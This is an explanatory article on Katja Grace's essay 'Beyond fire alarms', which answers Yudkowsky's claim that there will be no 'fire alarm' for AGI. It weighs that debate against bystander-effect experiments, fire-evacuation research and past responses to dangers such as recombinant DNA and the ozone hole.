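# Katja Grace's essay "Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck"

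## What did Yudkowsky argue, and where does Grace disagree?

"Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck" (2021) is Katja Grace's long essay about how groups of people respond to signs of danger. Grace uses "groupstruck" to mean hampered in any way by the fact that others are watching. Grace was the lead researcher of AI Impacts, which gathers evidence on how artificial intelligence is likely to develop, partly by surveying the researchers who build it.

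Grace's essay is a reply to "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", published in October 2017 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Yudkowsky argued that no event will make it respectable for everyone to act on the dangers of AGI, so anyone who waits for one will wait too long. Grace answered that people seldom need such an event to respond to dangers. Both essays start from the same experiment, which is more than half a century old.

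### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists Latané and Darley reported how students behaved when smoke began to enter the room where they were filling out a questionnaire. The experimenters released white smoke through a vent in the wall a few minutes after the students started, according to the psychology textbook of CNM, a community college in New Mexico. The smoke was fake, but the students had no way of knowing that. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

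Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups. Yudkowsky had given all three rates in an earlier blog post, *Bystander Apathy*. In the 2017 essay he gave the last one as a count, writing that five out of eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

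That 38% is much lower than it would be if the three people in each group had decided independently. If each stayed put with probability 0.25, as people did when alone, all three would stay put with probability 0.25³, or about 1.6%. About 98% of groups, or practically all eight, would then have contained a reporter, but only three did. A group rate of 38% is what one would get from three independent people who each had about a 15% chance of reporting. Being in a group had lowered each person's chance from 75% to nearly the level of the students who sat with actors. Eight groups is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from one in ten to three in four, but even the top of that range is far below 98%.

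The sessions with actors are weaker evidence, though people often cite their 10% figure because it is the most dramatic. Grace points out in a footnote that people in groups normally pool what they know and defer to each other a little, so someone whose two companions both seem sure that all is well has some reason to believe them. She adds that a lone person surrounded by actors who claimed to have thought AGI through and found it harmless would probably not make it a priority either, and that there would be nothing very wrong with that.

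This excuse doesn't apply when all three participants are real. None of them had any private reason to think the smoke was harmless, and any reassurance they took from one another originated within the group. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group has private doubts but takes the others' outward calm as a sign that they have none.

Readers who discussed Grace's essay online raised this difference more than once. One expected that two or more real participants would reliably do the right thing if a building fire alarm were also ringing, and another replied by citing the 38% figure. But that figure covers only the response to smoke without an alarm, since no alarm rang in the 1968 sessions.

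It is also unclear whether pluralistic ignorance is the right explanation. According to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, Latané and Darley explained bystanders' inaction more generally by diffusion of responsibility (each person assumes that someone else will step in) and social inhibition. Yudkowsky's argument depends on people failing to act because they are afraid of looking panicky.

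### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky begins with a puzzle about fire alarms. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was actually a fire. A ringing alarm is therefore weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who hesitate when they see smoke will leave when an alarm rings.

His solution is that the alarm creates common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Everybody hears the bell and knows that the others hear it, so nobody loses face by walking out. A "fire alarm" in Yudkowsky's sense is any event that does this job, making it common knowledge that acting on a danger is now socially acceptable. (Grace doubts that the devices on walls work this way.)

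Yudkowsky argues that if people hesitated over smoke because a fire seemed improbable, they should hesitate even more over a fire alarm, which is worse evidence of fire. They don't, so he concludes that their hesitation has another cause. He thinks they are afraid of looking foolish and mistake that fear for uncertainty about the fire.

Yudkowsky also responds to a view he often met in 2017, that AGI is so far off that nobody can usefully work on alignment, the problem of getting such systems to do what people intend. He argues that anyone who says this is in effect planning to start at some later signal, without naming the signal or what they would do when it came. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien ship due to land in thirty years, nobody would dismiss the news because thirty years is a long time.

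One reason Yudkowsky gives for not waiting for the signal is that experts misjudge timing even when they are close to a breakthrough. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky says that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. He argues that the date depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges by their own knowledge and by how hard the work is with current tools.

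Yudkowsky's two examples cannot show how often experts get this wrong, because he picked them and does not count the forecasts that proved right, though he grants that people also said "decades" when it really was decades. A failed forecast made with 90% confidence is not very damning either, since one in ten such forecasts should fail. The examples do support the more modest claim that a leading expert's failure to see how to do something is poor evidence that it is a long way off, and that is probably all Yudkowsky needs.

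In a more recent example, a panel of eminent AI researchers at a conference had agreed that AGI was very distant, and Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative replies. He thought that if they could not say what was impossible in two years, their confidence about the following decades did not come from any model of progress.

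Yudkowsky also used a survey, led by Grace, of 352 machine learning researchers. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but when the question was about automating every *occupation*, the figure was 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that respondents were giving whatever answer sounded respectable. Another possible explanation is that those asked about occupations had first given dates for several particular ones and may have pushed the last date later to stay consistent, which would still make the forecasts unreliable.

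Yudkowsky accepted that there would be signs that AGI was near, but argued that no one would be able to prove that was what they were. When a machine does something that people thought required real intelligence, they can conclude either that AI has come a long way or that the task was easier than it looked. The second conclusion is often right, because the first impressive feats that AI achieves tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, taught observers a lot about chess but little about general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was more worrying because its methods were more general, but he admitted that others could argue otherwise and that he could not prove them wrong. He concluded that there would be no fire alarm short of "an actual running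 AGI".

So people who plan to act "later" never do. Yudkowsky had seen this among MIRI's donors. People who gave one year tended to give the next, while people who planned to give "next year" were quite often still planning to a year later. He closes with a choice, which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted when announcing the essay: "You can either act despite that, or not act." He argues that not acting means waiting until it is too late to help much at best, and on average until the matter is essentially over.

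Yudkowsky offered a test for readers who felt that they were simply uncertain. In it, someone who puts the chance of AGI within some number of years at 50%, and finds this too uncertain to act on, imagines that everyone else on Earth also believes 50% and thinks a certain policy is the right response. If this situation feels very different even though the odds are the same, then doubt about the timing was not what held the person back.

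The test is clever, but it changes more than the risk of embarrassment. Universal support for a policy is some evidence that the policy is sound, and many policies work better when others join in. Someone who doubts that today's alignment research is useful might feel differently in the imagined world even if they aren't shy.

### Paralysis or slow escalation

Grace says she forcefully agrees with about half of this. The half she doesn't agree with includes the account of fire alarms and the weight Yudkowsky puts on there being none for AGI. She is agnostic about whether one will come, but doubts that people are waiting for one or need one. More likely, she writes, they are waiting for "the normal dance of accumulating evidence and escalating discussion", in which a few people speak up early and put up with the embarrassment. She compares the two pictures roughly as follows.

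| | Yudkowsky, as Grace reads him | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of being watched | People generally fail to act on a risk if others might judge their fear | People act less on average, so concern builds more slowly, but it does build |
| The years before AGI | The so-called uncertainty stays much the same | The evidence keeps changing, and so does the way society digests it |
| A fire alarm | It would lift the paralysis, but none exists for AGI | It would speed things up, as would any number of other unlikely events |
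| The choice for each person | Act now, while uncertain, or sit until it is too late | Decide how far along a gradual build-up to act |

Yudkowsky and Grace agree on a good deal. Both think something in social psychology pushes people towards doing too little, without properly accounting for the stakes, and both tell readers to distrust their own calm. Grace also concedes that the normal process looks "arguably fairly unhealthy" and not obviously up to the challenge.

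Yudkowsky wants people to act on the uncertain evidence they already have, because they will never feel freer to act than they do today. Grace thinks that someone whose best guess was that AGI called for no action should not change course merely on learning that there will be no alarm. As an analogy, she imagines that most people believe the world is flat and find it awkward to disagree. An event that settled the matter for everyone at once would be welcome, but nobody should come to believe the world is round merely because no such event is coming. She thinks people who see no need to act on AGI should first look at the evidence again, correct for the likelihood that embarrassment has made them too relaxed, and help make it easier for others to speak.

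### Is Grace's reading fair?

Grace says she may have misunderstood Yudkowsky. If so, she says, she is arguing against her own reading of his post, for the benefit of anyone who read it the same way. Some of that reading is clearly in the post. Yudkowsky says that alarms work through common knowledge, and his last paragraphs present a bare choice between acting and not acting.

The claim that people are waiting for an alarm is harder to attribute to Yudkowsky. He calls waiting "the implicit alternative strategy on offer" when discussing people who say that alignment work is premature. He infers from their position that they are waiting, and doesn't report that any of them said so. Grace partly recognizes this when she writes that people seem, at least implicitly, to expect an alarm. But her doubt that people are really waiting for one doesn't fully answer his argument that saying "later"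 without giving a date amounts to waiting, whatever they have in mind.

Her summary also makes his picture more static than it is. Yudkowsky expected that nobody would know how many more insights AGI required until very near the end, but he allowed for more funding and enthusiasm in the meantime, and for more respected figures openly taking up the cause, as Russell had. He even imagined a stage at which it becomes acceptable to say that AGI is perhaps fifteen years off. He thought this kind of escalation would come late and leave the argument unsettled. When Grace warns against seeing "total paralysis waiting for a magical fire alarm", she describes something starker than what he wrote, and Yudkowsky himself pointed to people already working on the problem.

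Grace presents Yudkowsky as believing that an alarm could end people's inaction, but in one respect he was more pessimistic. He also proposed a "law of continued failure", according to which institutions that handle a danger badly in many ways at once will not suddenly handle it well when a clear warning arrives. He wrote that no sign or threshold makes people wake up and start doing things right. This is in tension with his account of the smoke-filled room, in which an alarm bell is enough to get people to act, and he does not reconcile the two.

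Yudkowsky also gives reasons to act other than the missing alarm. He cites research agendas as proof that there was useful work to do in 2017, and he uses the alien ship to argue from the size of the stakes. But his essay largely takes the danger of AGI for granted. A reader who didn't already believe in that danger would find little in the essay except the point about alarms, and Grace's round-world objection holds for that reader.

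## Do people need an alarm before they act on a danger?

Grace tests Yudkowsky's idea that an alarm works by making it socially safe to leave. She looks first at alarms in buildings and then at the history of other dangers.

### Sitting through the bell

Grace found two films of people failing to respond to an alarm. One shows a rerun of the smoke experiment with a smoke alarm added, and the people sitting with actors still stay put. The other has only an alarm. People wait for someone to tell them what to do, many of them increasingly nervous, and leave quickly once a person in a vest orders them out. Grace also cites ten tweets about ignored alarms, including one about a meeting where representatives of the town fire marshal hesitated to leave.

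This evidence is thin. Dominic Abrams, the professor in the first film, told Grace that the participants were real but that his team never wrote the experiment up. The film also shows no group made up entirely of real participants. The tweets are all about people who stayed, so they can't show how often people leave. One of Grace's readers objected that some of the alarms were probably drills, like those in the reader's own university dormitory. That is a fair defence of the people who stayed, but it does little to support Yudkowsky's argument, because if a bell often rings for drills, everyone who hears it knows that the others may have good reason to ignore it.

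Grace's deadliest example is the 1979 fire at the Woolworths store in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. She quotes the evacuation expert Ed Galea, who said that diners who had paid for their meals could see the smoke and hear the alarms but thought they had time to finish eating. A witness remembered reading that rescuers had to drag one man out. Grace isn't sure how well the evidence supports a social explanation, such as embarrassment, and notes that the alarm may have come too late. The diners Galea describes might have stayed even if nobody had been watching, because they had paid and thought they had time.

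Even a few ignored alarms are a problem for a theory that relies on common knowledge. Suppose a fire alarm rings in an office, and Ann wants to leave but doesn't want to look timid. On Yudkowsky's account, she can leave because she knows everybody accepts the alarm as a good enough reason. But if she knows that people sometimes sit through alarms and smile at those who leave, she can't be sure everybody accepts it, and neither can her colleagues. Grace concludes that if alarms sometimes fail to create common knowledge, it will be hard for them to create it at all, unless people can somehow tell when an alarm has worked and when it hasn't.

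People can often know how others will respond to an alarm. Pupils in a school that empties at every bell, for example, know that the others will leave. Yudkowsky could also rely on something weaker than common knowledge, since someone may be willing to leave if they think their colleagues will probably approve. But an alarm that works by making approval somewhat more likely differs only in degree from a colleague who asks whether something is burning.

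Grace also asks what a fire alarm is supposed to make common knowledge. Her best candidate is that it is time to leave, which spares everyone from judging how much risk is too much. She rules out that there is a fire, because there usually isn't one. She also doubts that it is a small chance of fire, say 1%, because people have no idea what chance an alarm indicates. If an alarm went off in her own house when there was no smoke, and she went outside and called the fire brigade, she would expect to feel silly and to stand there alone.

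### Other ways an alarm could work

Grace offers several other explanations and thinks real alarms probably combine them. One is that an alarm gives people evidence that doesn't depend on their own judgment. Her housemates may think she is foolish if she gets up because she smells smoke, but not if she looks around when an alarm is ringing. She compares this to buying from IBM or hiring McKinsey, choices that are easy to defend if they turn out badly.

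An alarm can also give people a reason to leave other than fear. Grace thinks a frail mother who insisted on going outside at the first whiff of smoke would work just as well, as would beers waiting on the lawn. The noise can be such a reason, since even someone certain there is no fire may want to get away from it. Grace once fled an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that she nearly stopped worrying about fire, but she still remembers the sound with horror. People can also commit in advance to leaving, by saying that they aren't worried about the smoke but will go if the alarm rings.

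Authority probably matters more. Grace has seen people leave mostly in dormitories and schools, where anyone who stays risks an argument with the university police or the fire brigade. Whoever wrote the rule requiring people to leave did so long before any fire, and had no reason to feel embarrassed about being cautious.

Grace guesses that fire alarms help mainly by alerting people who haven't noticed a fire because they are asleep or in another part of the building. When she searched online for stories of alarms saving lives, she found people whom the alarm had woken or warned from elsewhere, but nobody who had watched the smoke without acting until the alarm sounded. She admits that such stories are less fun to tell about oneself.

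Most of these mechanisms can act more or less strongly. Evidence can be a little easier to defend, a noise can be a little more unpleasant, and an alarm can wake one person but not another. None of this requires a whole group to change its mind at once. Grace therefore groups alarms with loud bangs and the smell of smoke, as ambiguous signs that people judge and discuss.

Authority fits least well with Grace's conclusion that alarms are mostly incremental, yet she gives it a large role and recognizes that it "cuts to the chase". A rule that everyone must leave when the bell rings is a threshold, and it works because nobody has to weigh the evidence.

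### What fire researchers found

Fire researchers have better evidence than films and tweets, and much of it supports Grace. *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency* (Proulx and Sime, 1991) describes an experiment for the operator of the Newcastle metro. The researchers evacuated Monument, an underground station with a complicated layout, five times, changing what passengers heard and saw each time.

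| Evacuation | What passengers got | Among those the researchers called rapid and safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarm bell only | No |
| 2 | Bell and two members of staff | No |
| 3 | Bell and minimal announcements without instructions | No |
| 4 | Bell, two members of staff and announcements with instructions | Yes |
| 5 | Bell and improved announcements with instructions | Yes |

The bell alone did not work well, even though everybody on a platform can hear it and knows that the others can too. This suggests that a public signal is not enough to make leaving acceptable. Uniforms were not enough either. Proulx and Sime concluded that passengers need prompt instructions that explain what is happening, what to do and why. The experiment had only one evacuation of each kind, so chance differences in the crowd could have affected the results, but the two evacuations with clear instructions were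 the two that went well.

The experiment counts against the claim that a bell is enough to make people act, but it doesn't entirely rule out a role for common knowledge. A loudspeaker announcement is public, like a bell, and it may have worked partly because each passenger knew the others had heard the same order.

People at home do respond to fire alarms, though slowly. For *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, Proulx (1994) filmed drills in four apartment buildings of about 100 apartments each. A memo had told residents to expect a drill during the coming week. They began to leave between 30 seconds and more than 24 minutes after the alarm started, and most of those who heard it began to leave after about two and a half minutes. They had little reason to fear a fire, so most presumably left because they were supposed to, which fits Grace's explanation based on authority.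 The delay is hard to attribute to being watched by strangers, since residents were in their own homes when the alarm started.

False alarms are a large part of why people stay when an alarm sounds. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Evacuation*, an article for building engineers, says people ignore alarms in large buildings mainly because nuisance alarms are frequent. It also cites research in which 94% of occupants did not recognize the standard three-pulse evacuation signal or know that it meant they should leave. That signal was still new to many buildings, so more people might recognize an old-fashioned bell. But a signal that almost no one recognizes can't make it common knowledge that everyone should leave.

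A columnist for the magazine NFPA Journal (2017) heard at one airport that the porters ignored the alarms, which went off constantly, unless someone radioed to say that the emergency was real.

*The Process of Human Behavior in Fires* (Kuligowski 2009), a review of evacuation research for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an account close to Grace's. People notice a cue, interpret it, decide what to do and act, then start again whenever new information arrives. At first they tend to think that nothing bad is happening. They become more likely to conclude that there is a fire as cues accumulate and agree, when the information comes from an official source, and when they see others acting as if there were a fire. Frequent false alarms make that conclusion less likely.

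Proulx and Reid (2006) studied a real fire that began this way, in Chicago's Cook County Administration Building in October 2003. Shortly before 5 p.m., an employee on the twelfth floor smelled smoke, mentioned it to her co-workers and went to look. She found flames on top of a bookcase in a storage room, and the others then heard that there was a fire. This is a single case, but nobody in that office needed an alarm to start talking or looking.

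Another reader doubted that the metaphor carries over to AI, pointing out that nearly everyone has some experience of fire, so an alarm brings back memories and suitable responses, whereas nobody has experience of a machine far more intelligent than people. The review also supports this doubt, since Kuligowski found that experience of fires and training both make people more likely to recognize one. How well an alarm works may depend more on what its hearers already know than either essay allows.

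### Do alarms mostly wake people up?

Grace's main guess is easiest to test in homes. According to National Fire Protection Association figures in Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024), working smoke alarms cut the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%. Homes without working alarms probably differ in other ways that make fires deadlier, so the alarms may not account for the whole difference, but it is large.

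Chatham County's *Fall back, spring into fire safety*, a page from a local government in Georgia, gives more detailed figures for 2018 to 2022. Of deaths in US home fires, 43% were in homes with no smoke alarms and another 16% were in homes where the alarms failed to operate. Among deaths in homes where the alarms did work, 28% happened because the alarm failed to alert people, and 9% involved people who were alert to the danger and did not respond. Failing to respond to a ringing alarm is therefore a small part of the problem at home, although people also have the fewest onlookers to worry about there.

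Grace had tried to check her guess against statistics but ended up confused. She recalled that most fire victims were awake and that early afternoon was the deadliest time, but could not find the data again. She was wrong about the time of day, at least for homes in the United States. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Civilian Fire Fatalities in Residential Buildings (2017–2019)* (2021) reports that 49% of deaths occurred between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Those hours make up a third of the day, so there were nearly twice as many deaths per hour then as during the rest of the day.

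She remembered more accurately what victims were doing. Only 31% were asleep when they died, while 37% were trying to escape. But many of those trying to escape at night had presumably been asleep a few minutes earlier, and an earlier warning would have helped them.

So Grace seems to be right about homes, where an alarm mainly alerts people who don't know about the fire. In stations and large buildings, where people are awake and surrounded by strangers, instructions seem to matter most. Both findings suggest that an alarm does little just by making it respectable to leave.

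### Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

Grace then lists dangers other than fire that people became cautious about without, as far as she knows, a decisive signal: climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA, Covid and nuclear weapons. She calls her impression tentative, and her remarks on each case are brief. People most clearly acted on the danger in the cases of recombinant DNA and ozone, but both histories are more mixed than her list suggests.

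Recombinant DNA is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in hamsters, into bacteria of a kind that lives in the human gut. Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg put off the experiment. In 1973 scientists at a conference voted to raise the hazards of recombinant DNA publicly. In July 1974 Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. The Asilomar conference of February 1975 let most of the work resume under safety rules that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk.

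This is the escalation Grace describes, and it took less than four years. Nobody had fallen ill, and Grace notes that some scientists opposed the restrictions to the end. But the 1974 letter looks rather like an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because leading figures publicly told everyone in the field at once that stopping was the responsible thing to do. They could create that signal because three years of smaller worries had come first.

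Asilomar was also an easy case. A few hundred specialists controlled the work, and a pause did little more than delay their research. The harms they feared did not appear, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years. Asilomar shows that a small profession can act early on ambiguous evidence, but not how a whole society would deal with a danger that was real and expensive to avoid.

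Ozone is a harder test. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Grace, who had only skimmed Wikipedia on the subject, suggests that a 1976 US National Academy of Sciences report supporting the hypothesis was the nearest thing to an alarm. She likens the episode to one person smelling smoke, going to look for a fire, and coming back to tell friends. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps.

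Then progress slowed. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation, but not to cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in spring. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole probably sped up a process that already existed, which is the role Grace allows such events. Negotiations were already under way, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986. Scientists had also not yet settled what caused the hole when governments signed. But it is doubtful that the process would have been fast enough without the discovery. Eleven years of argument had produced bans on spray cans in a handful of countries,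 and binding international cuts followed the discovery in a little over two years.

The response came after the damage had begun. Because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover only in the 2060s.

### Is the lack of alarms the real trouble?

One of Grace's readers on the forum LessWrong accepted that alarms are rare but argued that their rarity is the problem. Ways of creating common knowledge are hard to build, the reader said, so for most dangers nobody builds them. The reader saw remarkably little evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster without an alarm, and cited Covid, the Challenger shuttle, Chernobyl and global warming as evidence that they don't.

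This is the best objection to her historical argument, because most of her cases show concern rather than timely action. She says that concern about Covid rose and fell in waves, with people judging one another for too much caution as well as too little. On climate change, she says that worry became compulsory on the political left without becoming universal. She thinks the bombing of Hiroshima was a natural moment for the whole world to take the risk of nuclear weapons seriously, but it is unclear what "evacuating" would have meant, and the second bomb fell three days later. People still disagree about how well humanity has handled the danger since then. The forum post *How good is humanity at coordination?* describes one camp that points to the many near misses and another that points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

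But the reader's examples don't show that an alarm was what people lacked. On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters argued against flying in the cold, and managers overruled them. The engineers had overcome any embarrassment but lacked the power to stop the launch. At Chernobyl, the operators did not know that inserting the control rods could briefly *raise* the reactor's power. Soviet specialists had observed this flaw at another plant in 1983, but secrecy kept the operators from learning about it. Both cases do count against Grace's argument, since warnings existed and had no effect, but an event that made worry respectable would not obviously have saved either crew.

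The World Health Organization raised an alarm about Covid on 30 January 2020, when it declared an international emergency, its highest formal level of alert at the time. Many governments still did little until March. This is the airport porters' problem on a larger scale, and it counts against the reader as much as against Grace.

Global warming is the reader's strongest example. Concern has been widespread for more than thirty years, and emissions kept rising through most of that time. It is hard to believe that people failed to act mainly because they were afraid of looking frightened. Cutting emissions costs each country money, while the benefits go to everyone, and a signal that made concern more acceptable would not change those incentives. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) has since questioned the common view that it is incredibly hard for people to agree not to build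 more dangerous AI, and asked what exactly the difficulty is supposed to be.

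## Why do people hold back in front of others, and does it make them too calm?

The burdens of acting and a lack of power explain much inaction, but Grace accepts that onlookers matter too. She uses the term "fear shame hypothesis" for Yudkowsky's diagnosis that people are less cautious in public because they expect others to judge them as fearful. The effect compounds in a group because each person's inaction reassures the others. Grace tentatively grants the hypothesis while arguing about alarms, but spends much of the rest of her essay doubting it.

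The reason people hold back matters because Yudkowsky wants his readers to recognize that their uncertainty about AGI is really embarrassment. If something else holds them back, his advice could mislead them.

### What people noticed in the smoke

The participants who stayed in the smoke told Latané and Darley afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Grace relates that many took it for steam or air conditioning vapour, and several thought it was smog, released to imitate a city. Two people from different groups suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and neither seemed bothered by this. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

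So nobody described wanting to leave but feeling too ashamed to. Latané and Darley favoured a slightly different explanation, that calm companions make people less likely to see the smoke as dangerous. Grace doesn't think the answers are strong evidence against fear shame, because someone who wanted to avoid looking scared might convince themselves that the smoke was steam. That is plausible, but if sincere denials fit the hypothesis as well as confessions would, asking people why they stayed can't confirm it either. Evacuation researchers also leave the question open. According to the review *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, other people's passivity may make someone perceive less danger or ignore their own judgement of it.

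The time people took to notice the smoke is a better clue. People sitting alone took a median of under five seconds, while in groups the first person to notice took a median of 20 seconds. People can't be ashamed of fearing smoke they haven't seen yet, so this delay suggests that fear of looking scared was not the only thing affecting people in groups. Latané and Darley guessed that people in company keep their eyes on their work to avoid seeming to stare, which is a social inhibition unrelated to fear. However, a delay of 15 seconds is far too short to explain why people then sat in the smoke for minutes.

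### Bystanders who could not see each other

An earlier experiment is harder to reconcile with the fear shame hypothesis. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) set out to explain newspaper reports that 38 neighbours had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping. Later researchers have questioned that account. Darley and Latané put each student alone in a small room to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom with other students, whose voices were actually recordings. One of these supposed students mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only the victim's microphone was on, so the real student could not find out what anyone else was doing.

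| Bystanders, including the student | Students who reported the seizure before it ended | Average response time | Chance that at least one bystander would report it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column follows from the second by a formula that Darley and Latané give. If each of *n* bystanders acts with probability *p*, at least one acts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

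The students held back more when they believed others were listening, although none of the others could see whether they got up. Darley and Latané attribute this mainly to diffusion of responsibility. They did find signs of embarrassment. Students worried about making fools of themselves by overreacting, and anyone who left the room had to face an assistant at the end of the hall. But the students who thought they were the only listener faced the same assistant. The number of bystanders instead changed how guilty a student would feel for doing nothing. The students who never reported the seizure were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked whether the victim was all right.

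Grace says it pains her to need two theories for two such similar results, but the figures suggest that two may be necessary. In the seizure experiment, the victim's chance of getting help in time was about the same with five bystanders as with one, though help would have come more slowly. In the smoke-filled room, a group of three was only about half as likely to report the smoke as one person alone. Divided responsibility doesn't obviously explain that drop. Unlike the students on the intercom, the people in the smoke could see one another's calm faces, so the comparison somewhat supports the idea that people misread each other's calm. It doesn't show that the calm came from shame. The emergencies also differed, and both experiments were small.

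### Capes, professors and falling money

Grace at first thought her own experience supported the fear shame hypothesis. During the Covid pandemic, she found it embarrassing to wear a heavy-duty respirator when nobody else was, even if wearing it was no trouble. Then she noticed that many acts involving no fear felt much the same, such as wearing a cape in public or correcting a professor's equation in front of the class, even when the lesson wouldn't make sense until someone corrected it. She also imagined hundred-dollar bills falling past the window of a room full of people filling out a questionnaire, and expected that getting up to fetch them would feel rather like getting up because of smoke.

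This is why she moves to the broader word "groupstruck", which leaves open what people are afraid of showing. She offers several alternatives to fear shame. People may worry about what onlookers might infer from their behaviour, including that they are gullible, ignorant of fashion or just weird. They may like doing what others do. Doing something different can feel like telling everyone else they are wrong, and so like provoking a fight. People may also dread making a scene.

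The explanation Grace develops furthest is that acting alone is a bid to be followed. When people are doing something together, it is polite to decide together what to do next, so anyone who gets up to leave is in effect proposing that everybody go. By the unspoken rules, others should follow only if that person has enough status. Leaving is therefore also a claim to status, and everyone sees at once whether it succeeds, so someone who only wants to get away from the smoke has no graceful way to leave.

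Grace has a case that separates this explanation from fear shame. Suppose the person says, "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." This announces the fear, so it should make leaving harder if people hold back out of shame. But it also frees everyone else from having to follow, so it should make leaving easier if people hold back because leaving is a bid for others to follow. Grace's intuition is that it makes leaving easier.

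That is a clever test, but Grace has only imagined running it. People often make a weakness less embarrassing by joking about it first, so the remark might work by reducing the shame. An experimenter could separate the two explanations better by announcing that the other people in the room had to stay and finish their questionnaires. Leaving would then look just as fearful as before, but nobody could take it as an invitation.

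Onlookers can also push people to act. *A Summary of the Bystander Effect* (2016) describes an experiment by Schwartz and Gottlieb in which participants watched on a screen as a stranger attacked a student. Among participants who believed someone else was also watching, those who thought nobody knew they were there helped less often and more slowly than those who expected to meet the others afterwards. The attack was unmistakable, so doing nothing was the embarrassing choice. This fits Grace's broader idea better than it fits fear shame, since the pressure to avoid looking bad can push people either to act or to hold back.

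### Are groups too calm?

When groups and individuals react differently, either could be mistaken. Grace suggests that three people who all doubt that some smoke is alarming may have better reason to stay put than one person with the same doubt. People on their own might also panic and check things that don't need checking, and being with others might calm them. On this view embarrassment is useful, and Grace advises anyone who feels it to "check whether it is a sign that you are doing something embarrassing".

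She adds that experimenters never put anyone in real danger, so the groups that sat still were correct and perhaps deserve some benefit of the doubt. This is too generous, because reporting the smoke would have taken only a short walk, which even a 1% chance of fire would have justified. And three people who each wait for the others to react have pooled very little information. The groups in the smoke seem to have been too calm. But that judgement depends on how easy the precaution was, so it doesn't carry over directly to dangers, such as AGI, that may be much harder to guard against.

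Grace finds mixed evidence outside the laboratory. People often warn against starting a panic, which would be odd if groups always underreacted. When she polled her Twitter followers, a sizeable minority said they were more often afraid of being judged for taking too little care than for taking too much. She guesses that society acts far more on AI risk and climate change than people would if each had to think about them alone. She concludes that pressure against showing fear is somewhat stronger overall than pressure to show it, but that reluctance to do anything conspicuous is the larger force.

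Later research confirms the bystander effect, the finding that a person is less likely to respond to an emergency when others are present. FORRT's chapter cites a 1981 review in which people alone helped more than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. By a standard conversion, an effect of that size would lower a 75% chance of acting to about 61%. The drop was far larger in the smoke-filled room, the most famous demonstration of the effect, where 75% fell to about 15%.

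Fischer and colleagues also found that the presence of others had less effect on whether people helped when they perceived the situation as dangerous. They attribute this to people recognizing dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. The British Psychological Society reported an example from an earlier experiment led by Fischer, in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of those who sat alone went to help, but only 6% of those who sat with another supposed participant did. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

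If people hold back most when a danger is unclear, they are especially likely to hold back about AGI if its signs stay arguable until the end, as Yudkowsky expects. However, Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect when the bystanders were not strangers, and when they were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing. The effect may therefore be weaker among people who work on AI, since they mostly discuss it with colleagues and friends.

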